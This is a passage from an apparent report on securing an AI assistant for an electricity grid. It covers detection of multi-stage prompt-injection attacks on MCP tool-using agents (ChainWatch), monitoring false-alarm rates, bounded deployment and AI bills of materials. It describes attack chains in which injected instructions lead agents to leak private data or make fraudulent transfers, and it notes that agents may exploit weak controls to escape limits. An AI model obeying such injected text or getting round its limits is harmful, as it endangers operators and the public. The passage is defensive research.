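*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) turns the promptware model into a detector design for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. During a session, an agent makes a series of tool calls, such as reading a file, looking up a record and sending a message. The MCP defences that the paper reviews mostly check each call or each server separately. An attacker can get past these defences with a series of harmless-looking calls, and the paper cites research in which such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

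ChainWatch would run as a proxy between the agent and its tools and examine every call and response. It has six stages of its own:

| Stage | Signs in the tool calls |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Requests for the list of tools; quick trials of several |
| 2. Trust building | Ordinary calls, little sensitive data, one server |
| 3. Injection | Instructions in a tool's output; a tool that doesn't match its description |
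| 4. Escalation | A change from reading to writing; more sensitive data |
| 5. Lateral movement | Calls across servers; edits to an agent's configuration; new agents starting |
| 6. Exfiltration | Data from an earlier call going out over the network |

The detector first converts each call into 20 numbers. Five record the type of action (read, write, execute, network or configure), and one measures how sensitive the call's contents are, with passwords scoring higher than file names. Four describe the flow of data, for example whether the call includes material from an earlier response. Three cover timing, since a rapid burst of calls suggests automation. The last seven record warning signs in the tool's output, such as text phrased as a command, an outside web address or a change in the tool's definition since the last call.

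A hidden Markov model then assigns each call to a stage. This is a standard statistical method for working out a sequence of states that nobody can observe directly from evidence that they can. It needs three sets of probabilities: which stage a session starts in (π), how likely each stage is to follow another (A), and how likely each stage is to produce a call with given features (B). For a session with calls v₁, v₂ and so on, each possible sequence of stages s₁, s₂ and so on gets the score

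π(s₁) · B(v₁ | s₁) · A(s₁, s₂) · B(v₂ | s₂) · …

and the sequence with the highest score is the best explanation of the session.

Suppose the grid assistant lists its tools, which looks like stage 1, and then opens a ticket that contains a command addressed to the assistant. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. A session moves from stage 1 to stage 2 (trust-building) with probability 0.3 and to stage 3 (injection) with probability 0.1. A call returns text like this 1% of the time in stage 2 and 40% of the time in stage 3. Multiplying the two probabilities for each stage gives 0.003 for stage 2 and 0.04 for stage 3, so stage 3 is about 13 times as likely, even though the transition probabilities alone favor stage 2.

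ChainWatch has no real values for these probabilities yet. Narayan and colleagues leave them to be estimated from labelled sessions. Their model also has no state for ordinary work, since every call belongs to one of the six attack stages. An engineer's normal session would therefore have to be classified as reconnaissance and trust building that never lead to a later stage.

Five rules then look at the last ten calls:

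- R1 gives a warning if access to sensitive data directly follows reconnaissance.
- R2 gives a warning if sensitive data is moving and the session involves two or more servers.
- R3 blocks the call if it would send out data that a late-stage call read within the previous five steps.
- R4 gives a warning if the session jumps forward two or more stages.
- R5 blocks a change to configuration at stage 4 or later.

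The paper works through how the design would handle five attacks from earlier research. In one, an attacker posts an issue with hidden instructions in a public GitHub repository. A developer's agent lists the repositories (stage 1), opens the issue (stage 3), reads a private file (stage 4) and tries to publish its contents (stage 6). R3 would block that last call. The other attacks make a fraudulent bank transfer, divert WhatsApp messages, spread from one coding agent to another, and steal login keys.

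The tracing shows how the rules are meant to work, but it isn't a test. Narayan and colleagues chose the feature values by hand and call ChainWatch a "design specification", not a running system. The examples also don't entirely fit the rules. In the WhatsApp case, the paper reports a critical alert, but only R4 fires, and R4 gives only a warning and wouldn't block the messages. R3 supposedly stops the bank transfer, but the only reads in that attack occur at stages 1 and 2. Narayan and colleagues plan to test the detector on an existing benchmark, MCP-SafetyBench. Nobody appears to have published results from a benchmark or live use yet, so its real detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

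Narayan and colleagues warn that R2 could flag legitimate work that involves several services. The grid assistant uses documents, tickets and grid data to answer routine questions, so it might trigger R2 constantly. The final stage in ChainWatch is also data leaving the network, whereas the grid attack ends with harmful advice on a screen, which isn't a tool call.

### Where the evidence would be

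The promptware stages are a better guide to which records the company needs for the grid assistant. The table follows a longer attack than the one Thapa and colleagues imagined, which involved only the stages in the first and last rows.

| Stage | What happens | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Someone uses a vendor's account to replace a switching procedure in the document portal, and the assistant retrieves it | Portal logins; document history; the assistant's retrieval log |
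| Privilege escalation | The new text persuades the model to ignore a rule, such as checking the current grid layout | Full text of prompts and answers |
| Reconnaissance | The assistant lists its tools or requests grid data that nobody asked for | Tool-call log; query log of the grid data server |
| Persistence | The assistant copies the false procedure into a ticket, where it will find it again | Audit trail of the ticket system |
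| Command and control | The assistant fetches new instructions from an outside web page | Firewall, web proxy and domain-name records |
| Lateral movement | A maintenance planning tool reads the ticket and repeats the procedure | The planning tool's retrieval log; traffic between the systems |
| Actions on objective | The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action and the operator carries it out | Answer log; control system command log; historian |

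These records are in at least five systems, and some may not exist. Narayan and colleagues point out that MCP does not require anyone to log tool calls. The vendor hosts the model, so it may be the only party with the full prompts. A later section discusses how many operators have this kind of visibility.

Collecting only one of these records would miss most of the attack. In *SynthChain*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) staged seven supply chain attacks on Windows and Linux machines and checked which steps appeared in which logs. The best single source covered about 39% of the steps, by a weighted measure, and a combination of two covered 64%. More sources didn't always help, because some mostly added noise and repetition. A company with a small budget may therefore do better with two well-chosen logs than with a plan to collect everything.

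One of the two should probably come from the network. *Network-Level Guardrails* illustrates why with an example in which a user asks an agent for the time in India, and the agent calls its clock tool and answers.

In the full case, from *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026), the tool-call log would have recorded only a question about the time, and a language model that reviewed the session judged it harmless. But the network trace showed heavy traffic to an internal device, consistent with copying out the device's configuration.

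Somebody also has to connect the records, and language models can do some of this work. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports that eight models found between 46% and 96% of the steps in an attack from its logs, and that every step they reported was real. The weaker models relied too much on labels that another security tool had attached. The logs contained an attack, so the result doesn't show how often a model would report one when there was none.

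### The false-alarm arithmetic

The strongest argument for linking stages is that attacks are so rare that most alarms from a single detector will be false. Suppose the vendor's customers together start 100,000 assistant sessions a day, one of which is an attack. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 1,250 will be real, so the analysts will soon stop reading them.

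Now suppose the attack has five stages, each with its own detector of the same quality, and the analysts hear about a session only if at least three detectors flag it. If each detector fires with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three detectors out of five. For the attack, p is 0.8 and the sum is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 94%. For an ordinary session, p is 0.01 and the sum is just under one in 100,000, or about one false alarm a day. The rule catches more attacks than a single detector and raises a thousandth as many false alarms, and about half of its alarms are real.

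| Detectors that must fire | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | About 4,900 a day |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | About 98 a day |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | About 1 a day |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | About 1 every 200 days |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | About 1 every 270 years |

One attack a day is a high estimate. If there were only one a year, the three-of-five rule would produce about 360 false alarms a year and at most one real one, which is still manageable. The single detector would produce about 365,000 false alarms. Large networks have even more data to sift through. Slides from Lockheed Martin (2015) put the company's own total at 1.75 billion sensor events a day.

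*S-DAPT-2026* (2026) describes a system that groups related alerts and responds to a full or partial sequence of attack stages within a set period. Grouping also makes each alarm more useful. It can combine hundreds of related alerts into one incident that an analyst can read as a story, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

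But a rule that counts alarms can't recover a sign of an attack that the first detector didn't flag. *DeepChronos* (2026) makes this objection to most earlier systems, which detect events first and link them later. Its method uses knowledge of how attacks progress to classify each event as suspicious or not.

### When the stages are not independent

The calculation works only if a miss or a false alarm at one stage doesn't make another more likely. In practice it often will.

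An attacker who logs in with a trusted engineer's stolen credentials may look normal to every detector, because they all treat that engineer's activity as legitimate. If one attack in five avoids all five detectors this way, and the detectors catch every stage of the other four attacks, each detector still scores 80% in testing. But the three-of-five rule now catches 80% of attacks instead of 94%, the same as one detector. Assante and Lee had this kind of attacker in mind when they warned defenders not to assume that every threat involves malware. Someone with a password for the company's remote-access system can skip weaponisation and use the normal connection for delivery, exploitation and control.

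Routine maintenance has the opposite effect. A contractor may log in at an odd hour, read many procedures, query grid data, update a batch of tickets and connect to several systems, all for good reasons. If just 100 of the 100,000 daily sessions are like this and set off all five detectors, the rule produces about 100 false alarms a day instead of one. Each detector can still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, because these 100 sessions are only a tenth of its 1,000 daily false alarms. A vendor could therefore report accurate figures for each detector without showing the customer how the combination will perform.

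A rule that requires three alarms is also weak against short attacks. If an attack crosses only three stages, all three detectors have to fire, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. With four stages, the chance of at least three alarms is 82%. Of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, three crossed two stages, 11 crossed three, 13 crossed four and nine crossed five. If attacks on the assistant had the same mix of lengths, the rule would catch about 69% of them, which is worse than a single detector that covers initial access. Attacks and failures with no visible stages are even harder to catch, and a later section covers them.

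The assumed quality of the detectors also looks optimistic for AI agents. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested several detectors on recorded agent sessions. XGBoost, a widely used method, caught 93% of attacks on one benchmark with a 7% false-alarm rate, but only 64% on another, with a 27% false-alarm rate. These detectors judge a whole session after it has ended, so they aren't stage detectors. But if each of the five stages had a detector with the first benchmark's rates, the three-of-five rule would still raise about 300 false alarms a day. With the second benchmark's rates, it would raise about 13,000.

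Zavrak also found that detectors do little better than guessing if they are given only tool names and response sizes, without the text. So the grid company would have to let its monitoring system read the contents of tickets and grid notes, some of which are confidential. Detectors also scored up to 26 percentage points higher when the test included tasks from their training, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A vendor's demonstration on familiar tasks would overstate a detector's performance in the same way.

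The company can check the most important assumption itself. It could run the detectors silently for a few months, including a planned outage when contractors are busy, and count how often several detectors flag the same harmless session. That would measure false alarms. To measure missed attacks, it would have to hire testers to attack the assistant and give some of them a real engineer's password.

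## The case for limiting what the AI component can do

Monitoring will miss some attacks, such as those by an intruder using a real engineer's password, and last month's bill of materials won't show that somebody altered a procedure this morning. Supporters of bounded deployment therefore treat both controls as secondary. They would design the AI component and the plant around it so that bad output can't do much damage even if nobody notices it.

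There is a technical reason to start with these limits when the AI component is a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools can do, and to constrain those tools with ordinary, predictable code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

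Broad permissions can also defeat monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, describes a fictional procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action they record. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

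### The CSIRO review

Thapa and colleagues argue for bounded deployment in critical infrastructure in particular. They searched mainly for work from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226 for their review. They split each of five broad questions into ten narrower ones, which they call probes, such as where and how control passes between operators and AI systems. They recorded which probes each source addressed, then merged the fifty probes into 21 categories, partly because the same evidence often answered several of them. The five broad questions became the review's "risk dimensions".

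| Dimension | Question | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can an attacker get in through data, models or suppliers? | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How do failures spread to other systems? | 23 |
| Control authority | Who really controls the outcome when something goes wrong? | 40 |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover from a failure? | 35 |

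The case for bounded deployment depends heavily on how failures spread and who is in control. The review by Thapa and colleagues has far fewer sources on these dimensions than on new attack and defence capabilities, although a source can count towards several dimensions. They acknowledge that the evidence on spread is sparse and that their choice of questions may have influenced what they found. They also warn that the counts show how much people have written about a danger, not how often it occurs.

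The review recommends bounded deployment as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions, but reports no test of this approach. It also lists the design of bounded systems as an open research problem, so an operator who accepts the advice will have to work out much of the design alone.

Thapa and colleagues then compare AI security research with the conditions in which operators work, and derive five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would be useful in practice. The most relevant here is detection-to-containment latency, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody confirms it is under control. In an invented example, a monitor raises an alarm two minutes after the grid assistant gives bad advice. An analyst takes ten minutes to check the alarm and five to reach the control room, and the shift manager takes three more to suspend the assistant, for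 a total of 20 minutes. If the operator follows the advice after five minutes, the suspension comes too late, even if the detector is perfectly accurate. A limit already in place on what the assistant can do doesn't have this delay.

The other criteria are less about speed:

- Explainability: can the operator tell whether to trust the advice, override it or fall back on another method?
- Adversarial robustness: does the system stay safe when an attacker combines several methods, such as a poisoned document and a dishonest employee?
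- Supply-chain risk mitigation: can the operator list the components, verify their origins and quickly replace a suspect one?
- Incident response: can staff preserve the prompts and retrieved documents as evidence while keeping the service running?

Two of these call for much the same work as the controls in the previous sections. Thapa and colleagues list dependency inventories and runtime monitoring among their priorities for operators, along with bounded deployment. They object only to relying on inventories and monitoring alone. Records of a model's origin and integrity, for example, don't prove that it will behave safely in a plant. CISA also combines the approaches, in a chapter on oversight and failsafes that tells operators to inventory AI components and anything that relies on them, and to log their inputs and outputs.

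### Limits on the grid assistant

Suppose an attacker has altered a switching procedure that the grid assistant reads, and nobody has noticed. The table shows what several limits would do.

| What the attacker tries | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Have the assistant operate breakers | Advisory-only use, with no account on the control system | Fails |
| Have it copy the false procedure into tickets | Read-only access to tickets | Fails, but the altered original remains |
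| Have it fetch new instructions from a website | No outside connections except to the hosted model | Fails, unless the attacker also controls the vendor's service |
| Reach the control network through the grid data connection | One-way data flow | Fails |
| Persuade an operator to take an unsafe action | Independent check of the switching plan; protective relays | The check may catch it; the relays limit damage to equipment |
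| Leave staff helpless once the company turns the assistant off | Practised manual procedures | Work continues, but more slowly |

The limits on permissions and connections are the easiest to trust because they don't depend on anyone's judgement. But restricting the AI to giving advice would not have prevented the harm in the original scenario, where a person carried out the advice.

Narrowing the assistant's job could have helped. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. On a strict reading, the company should use the assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance, but never ask it which breakers to open during an emergency, even though that is when operators most want its help.

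For the grid data connection, CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no standing access to the network. A data diode, which physically lets data travel in only one direction, can enforce this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in guidance on isolating vital systems, warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations, for example by dropping the handshakes that two systems exchange. Even with one-way flow, an attacker who controls the assistant could steal whatever grid data the company has exported to it, so the company also has to limit what it exports.

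Human approval is harder to get right. The operator in the scenario approved the action, so another approval button would add little unless the operator also sees information from a different source. *RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for grid operators in which a language model never controls the grid directly. Before a high-impact action, a digital twin (a continuously updated simulation of the grid) checks that the action is plausible, and an operator then has to confirm it. Low-risk responses are automatic.

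In a laptop test, the simulation checked 15 possible equipment losses on a small standard test network in about a quarter of a second. This suggests that such a check needn't add much delay, although a national grid is far larger. The test used simple stand-ins for several parts of the design and involved no operators, so it doesn't show whether they would reject bad advice. For the grid assistant, the simulation would also need live data from the control system, because if it relied on the same altered documents, it could approve the same mistake.

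If the operator goes ahead anyway, the protective relays are the last limit. They measure current and voltage and disconnect equipment at preset values, whatever the assistant has recommended. This protects the equipment but not necessarily the electricity supply. In one scenario from Kekatos and colleagues, the loss of one 400-kilovolt line overloads two parallel lines, which the relays could then disconnect too. Bad advice from the assistant could also lead staff to change the rel
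 settings, so the company would have to keep those settings out of the assistant's job and require a separate engineering review for any change.

### Going back, and going without

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked, such as last week's documents or an older version of the assistant. Somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, although they don't have to know the cause. CISA recommends setting performance and safety thresholds in advance, so that the plant reverts to a non-AI system if the AI system's output falls below them. This works for drift as well as for attacks, because the trigger is poor output rather than evidence of an intruder. However, a bad but plausible switching recommendation might not trigger it, and restoring the documents afterwards won't undo a blackout that the recommendation caused.

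The grid company also can't restore an older version of a model that runs on the vendor's servers. It has to settle that in the contract. CISA suggests several conditions for vendors:

- The contract describes the product's AI features in detail, and the operator controls when to disable them.
- The vendor tells customers if it discovers signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This is broader than the usual duty to report software flaws.
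- A data policy states where the operator's data goes and whether the vendor may train models on it.

CISA also tells buyers to ask whether the product can run on their own premises, or without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. This ability matters most in a crisis. CISA wants operators to have plans for running essential services in isolation "for weeks to months", according to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive.

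The Australian Signals Directorate's isolation guidance describes a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five steps. It first cuts off remote workers' access to OT, then remote access from its own premises. Third, it cuts all connections between OT and other networks. It then cuts lower-priority links between OT networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. A grid assistant on the business network would lose its live data at the third step, unless the company kept a one-way feed. If the control room can't work without the assistant, the company can't safely take that step.

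Isolation also has drawbacks. Staff have to do some work by hand and move files on removable media, which can carry infections. Isolated systems miss patches, which makes it harder to act on a supplier's security notice. It is also harder to get outside help with monitoring, because outsiders can see less of what is happening.

### What the limits cost

How much benefit an operator gives up by limiting an AI component depends largely on how quickly the job must be done. CISA's guidance includes a fictional project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. Read-only access and human approval would reduce this project's benefit very little, since the maintenance team has a month to look at each warning. A controller that uses a small model to balance loads can't wait for a person, so a better limit is a fixed range of permitted outputs, enforced by a separate device.

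Security work is a more awkward case. Thapa and colleagues say attackers have an advantage partly because defenders must wait for approvals and human checks, but they also recommend approval gates. Automatic low-risk responses, like those in Kekatos and colleagues' design, are a reasonable compromise if somebody has classified the risks correctly. But small actions can add up to a large one. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain actions in unexpected ways that turn minor errors into major problems, and it wants designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

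The most serious objection to human approval is that operators may approve by habit. If the assistant made 2,000 recommendations a year and four were dangerous, an operator would see about 500 sound recommendations for each dangerous one, and after a few months would have little reason to study the next one closely. Thapa and colleagues call this over-reliance "automation bias" and think the persuasive output of large models makes it worse.

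Operators could reduce the problem by requiring human approval only for actions with serious consequences. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses. But it warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills staff need to run equipment manually. Staff who have stopped questioning the assistant may also have forgotten how to work without it, so human approval and manual operation could fail together. The only real remedy is regular practice without the assistant, which takes staff time and gives up some of the assistant's benefit.

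An agent may also find a way around its limits. In August 2026, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents can take unsafe actions by exploiting software flaws or weak security controls. This is a reason to enforce the limits outside the agent's reach, with a diode or a relay. An instruction in the agent's prompt or a permission setting that the agent can change is much weaker.

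Finally, a company can't restrict the permissions of an AI component it doesn't know it has. A vendor may build a model into a routine product without saying so, or an engineer may paste grid notes into a public chatbot to solve a problem quickly. Thapa and colleagues call such unapproved use shadow AI and suggest that employers offer an approved alternative. A bill of materials could reveal the vendor's model but not the engineer's chatbot, which the company is more likely to find in its network logs. Bounded deployment therefore needs some of the information that the other two controls provide.

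Limits on a whole network are a partial exception, because they apply to every device on it. If a new controller contains an unlisted model that tries to contact its maker, a one-way connection will still block the reply. But the controller may already be authorized to open a valve, and engineers who don't know that a model decides when to open it have no reason to add an independent limit.

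## Can a bill of materials for AI be complete and stay accurate?

In the PHP emergency, the grid company relied on the vendor's list. If the list had omitted PHP, the search would have found nothing, and staff might have left the document portal online. Researchers have measured how often lists have gaps like this, mostly for ordinary open-source software. Those measurements apply to the grid assistant's libraries and document portal, which are ordinary software too. The model and the retrieval documents raise further problems, and there is much less evidence about those.

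### Several tools, one program

A large program can contain thousands of libraries, so developers use generators, which scan a project's files and write the SBOM. Popular free ones include Syft, Trivy and cdxgen. Researchers test them by running several on the same project and comparing the resulting SBOMs.

Early tests of the tools that generate software bills of materials gave poor results. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of six generators for Java software, which missed many of the libraries. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites another comparison in which no tool produced complete and accurate lists for every kind of software. These tests are now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed.

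The changes haven't made the tools agree, though. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 projects in October 2024 and repeated the test with newer versions a year later. Average agreement between two tools on a project's packages was 8% to 13% in the first round, depending on the programming language, and 7% to 9% in the second. Even the old and new versions of the same generator agreed on only about half the packages, so a company that updates its tool may get lists that don't match its old ones.

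Some of this disagreement is about labels. Wang and colleagues counted two entries as the same package only if more than their names matched. If a matching name had been enough, one pair of tools would have agreed on 76% of packages in C and C++ projects instead of 3%, but the results for most pairs would have changed little.

Low agreement also doesn't show which tool is wrong. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) compared four generators on 10,000 popular GitHub projects. For 600 of the projects, they also built a reference list, for example by installing the software in a clean environment and recording which packages were installed. The table shows the share of real packages each tool missed and the share of its entries not on the reference list.

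| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Missed 43%, extra 66% | Missed 62%, extra 53% | Missed 13%, extra 12% |
| Microsoft | Missed 34%, extra 56% | Missed 2%, extra 21% | Missed 20%, extra 12% |
| Trivy | Missed 68%, extra 80% | Missed 45%, extra 44% | Missed 74%, extra 35% |
| Syft | Missed 66%, extra 87% | Missed 63%, extra 44% | Missed 60%, extra 36% |

Some of the extra entries may be real packages that only developers need, such as testing tools. Microsoft's result for Java shows that a nearly complete list is possible. The Python results are more worrying because developers write so much AI software in Python. The best tool missed a third of the packages and gave the right version for only 70% of those it found, so by a rough estimate it listed fewer than half of all the packages with the correct version.

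A version number missing from a bill of materials causes false alarms. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a vulnerability database for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a Python packaging tool, they found two flaws. A search without the version returned six, with no way to tell which ones mattered. Searches using GitHub's lists turned up more vulnerabilities than searches using other tools' lists in almost every language, but some of those matches may concern versions that the project doesn't use.

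### Where the differences come from

How complete and accurate a bill of materials is depends heavily on which files its generator can read. A developer usually writes a short manifest that names the libraries the project needs and often allows a range of versions. During installation, a package manager chooses exact versions, fetches the libraries that those libraries need, and may record everything in a lockfile. A generator that has only the manifest must leave out the exact versions and additional libraries or fill them in by guesswork.

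In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) used fresh lockfiles as the reference for 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen listed 99% of the packages, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists, which a company could easily misread as a sign that its software has no problems.

The low JavaScript figures are less serious than they look, because Syft and Trivy are meant to leave out packages that developers use only to build or test the software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 development packages. An operator mostly cares about the packages the finished program needs, although an attacker can also get in through a build tool. The main problem is that the tools exclude development packages inconsistently.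 Syft leaves them out for one JavaScript package manager but includes them for two others, and a bug in Trivy can remove a development package while keeping the packages it brought in.

Package names can also be inconsistent. If a project installs a package under an alias, Syft lists the real name while cdxgen and Trivy list the alias, so a search for one name would miss the other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Python image library that developers install as "opencv-python" but refer to in their code as "cv2".

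Better programming won't fix all of this. According to Prado and colleagues, the two main SBOM formats explain in detail how to record a dependency but not precisely which dependencies to record. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) says earlier research never settled the more basic question of what counts as a component. Some facts are also hard for a scanner to find in a project's files. None of the three tools in the Prado study ever filled in the supplier's name, which the US minimum elements have required since 2021.

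*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. The study started from 2,414 projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. Given lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced identical lists that contained every package with the right version. But the lockfile was both the input and the standard for checking the output, so the test shows that the tools can copy a lockfile correctly, not that the lockfile includes everything in the finished product. Creating a lockfile for an older project can also be hard. The study's automatic method worked for 96% of the Rust projects that lacked one but only 19% of the Python projects, mostly because Python developers use many incompatible build tools.

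Even a correct list can lead to a lot of wasted work. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 flaws that scanners had reported from accurate lists of 16 projects, and confirmed only nine. They couldn't confirm the rest mainly because the projects never ran the flawed code. A supplier can use a VEX statement to tell customers that its product doesn't run the flawed code, but it has to do the analysis first.

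These studies support requiring vendors to supply lists rather than leaving operators to scan products. A vendor that keeps its lockfiles can already produce a good list of open-source packages, which an outsider often can't do. However, all four studies used open-source projects, so they don't show how well industrial vendors would list the contents of products that also contain private code.

### Old equipment with nobody to ask

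A control room may depend on a twenty-year-old device whose maker has closed and whose source code nobody can find. The operator has only the firmware, the compiled program stored on the device. To list its software components, an analyst unpacks the firmware, searches for text naming libraries and their versions, and compares function names and other features with an index of known libraries.

Manufacturers of small devices make each step harder, usually to save space. According to *Automated SBOM-Driven Vulnerability Triage for IoT Firmware* (2026), they may compress the files in an unusual format that needs special tools, strip out the names of functions, or merge a library into the main program so that there is no separate file to inspect.

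The index is also incomplete. *RelicBOM* (2026) points out that existing methods can identify only known components, and that a vendor's private components were never in a public index. QNX, a commercial operating system for embedded devices, was missing from the index the paper examined, and two scanning tools didn't report it either. *Toward Cybersecurity Testing and Monitoring of IoT Ecosystems* (2025) describes an attempt to make an "aftermarket" SBOM this way. The work was still mostly manual, and the researchers expected the list to be incomplete.

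A small AI model inside a controller's firmware would probably be even harder to identify, since these tools look for known software libraries and the vendor may have trained the model itself. But a careful list for old equipment is likely to stay accurate, because a controller that nobody has updated for ten years probably won't change in the next year. The grid assistant's vendor can write a fairly complete list on the first day, but parts of it soon go out of date.

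### What public model pages leave out

Many vendors build on models from public sites such as Hugging Face, so the quality of an AI SBOM partly depends on what the original developers published there. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AI SBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scored each AI SBOM's completeness out of 100. The average was 54, and none scored above 69.

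Every list had the model's name and version, but other entries were often missing:

| Entry | Share of lists that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| At least one dataset | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The description field was almost never blank, but it nearly always held a placeholder, which a check for empty fields alone would have missed.

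The zero for training information is harder to interpret. Seven fields in this part of the list, including the model's intended use, were empty for every model. Some of the nearly 98,000 pages surely mention what the model is for, so the generator probably doesn't extract those fields. The dataset figure is more informative, although a page that names one dataset may leave out others. The published field-by-field results don't include the parent model, which the grid company would need to trace GridLM back to OpenBase.

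### Lists that update themselves

If written lists go out of date, software could monitor the AI system and update them. A team led by Petar Radanliev at the University of Oxford has published three designs of this kind.

The first, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026), describes a set of small programs that run alongside an AI job. The programs list the installed libraries before the job starts, record which libraries and models it loads, look up known flaws and hash the results. The team tested the design mainly on one job, a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated secure research environment, and compared it with manual records and an ordinary SBOM. They report 98.7% reproducibility, 96.2% precision in matching vulnerabilities and a 63% cut in manual oversight.

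Reproducibility here means that running the job again in another environment gives the same list and the same results, byte for byte. That is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because a tool that omits the same library every time is also reproducible.

The second design, in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026), combines the list with records of what the software did to decide whether a flaw is exploitable. In a test on about 10,000 component entries in artificial workloads, 96% of the flaws it marked as exploitable really were, and it found 92% of all the exploitable flaws. It also raised up to 42% fewer false alarms than matching from a list alone. The team presents these figures as evidence that the design is feasible and doesn't claim the same accuracy in real deployments.

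*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) uses one program to reconstruct the original environment, another to watch for changes and a third to assess flaws. The team reports that this approach was better than established record-keeping tools at capturing dependencies that appear only while software is running.

The results are promising for a vendor that runs its own models. They are less useful to the grid company, because the monitoring programs in all three designs need access to the environment where the AI runs, and GridLM runs on the vendor's servers. The company would have to persuade the vendor to install the programs and share their output.

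### Changes after the list is written

The vendor can replace GridLM without changing the product name. The grid company has no copy of the model to check, so it would have to rely on the vendor to announce the change. A contract could partly address this by requiring the vendor to attach a version identifier to every answer, which the company can log. The company could also ask the assistant the same test questions each week, but answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a small change would be hard to spot. There seems to be no published count of how often vendors change hosted models without telling customers.

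Retrieval documents change much faster. Suppose the assistant searches 20,000 documents, staff edit 50 of them a day, and the list contains one hash for the whole collection. That hash stops matching after the first edit, and from then on a mismatch shows only that someone has edited something, which the company already knows. A separate hash for each document works better. After 30 days, at most 1,500 documents would have changed, and the company could confirm that the rest had not. To explain the changes, it would need a record of who edited what and when. Adding that record would turn the inventory into a change log, much like the document history that kill-chain monitoring would collect anyway.

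AI coding tools can leave the ordinary software rows incomplete. *SBOMs Under Pressure*, a personal blog post (Trent, 2026), describes how a coding agent can copy a function from an open-source library, reword it and paste it into a product. If the function had a flaw, the product now has it too, but no manifest or lockfile mentions the library. A scan of the finished product may also miss the function because its wording has changed.

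Coding tools also invent package names. Trent cites research from the USENIX Security conference that put the average rate at about 19.7%. Attackers can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package. A good generator will then list the malicious package correctly, but only after it is in the product. An agent can also choose its tools while running, after the vendor has finished the list.

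Trent gives no figure for how often copied code ends up in products, and programmers pasted code from websites long before they had AI tools. Copying has probably become more common because it is faster, but that is a guess until somebody measures it.

### The grid assistant's list after a month

Suppose the vendor wrote the grid assistant's list on 1 October 2026, and the company opens it again on 1 November.

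| Entry | State after a month | Can the company tell? |
|---|---|---|
| GridAssist 4.2 | Correct unless the vendor has released an update | Yes, from the version number |
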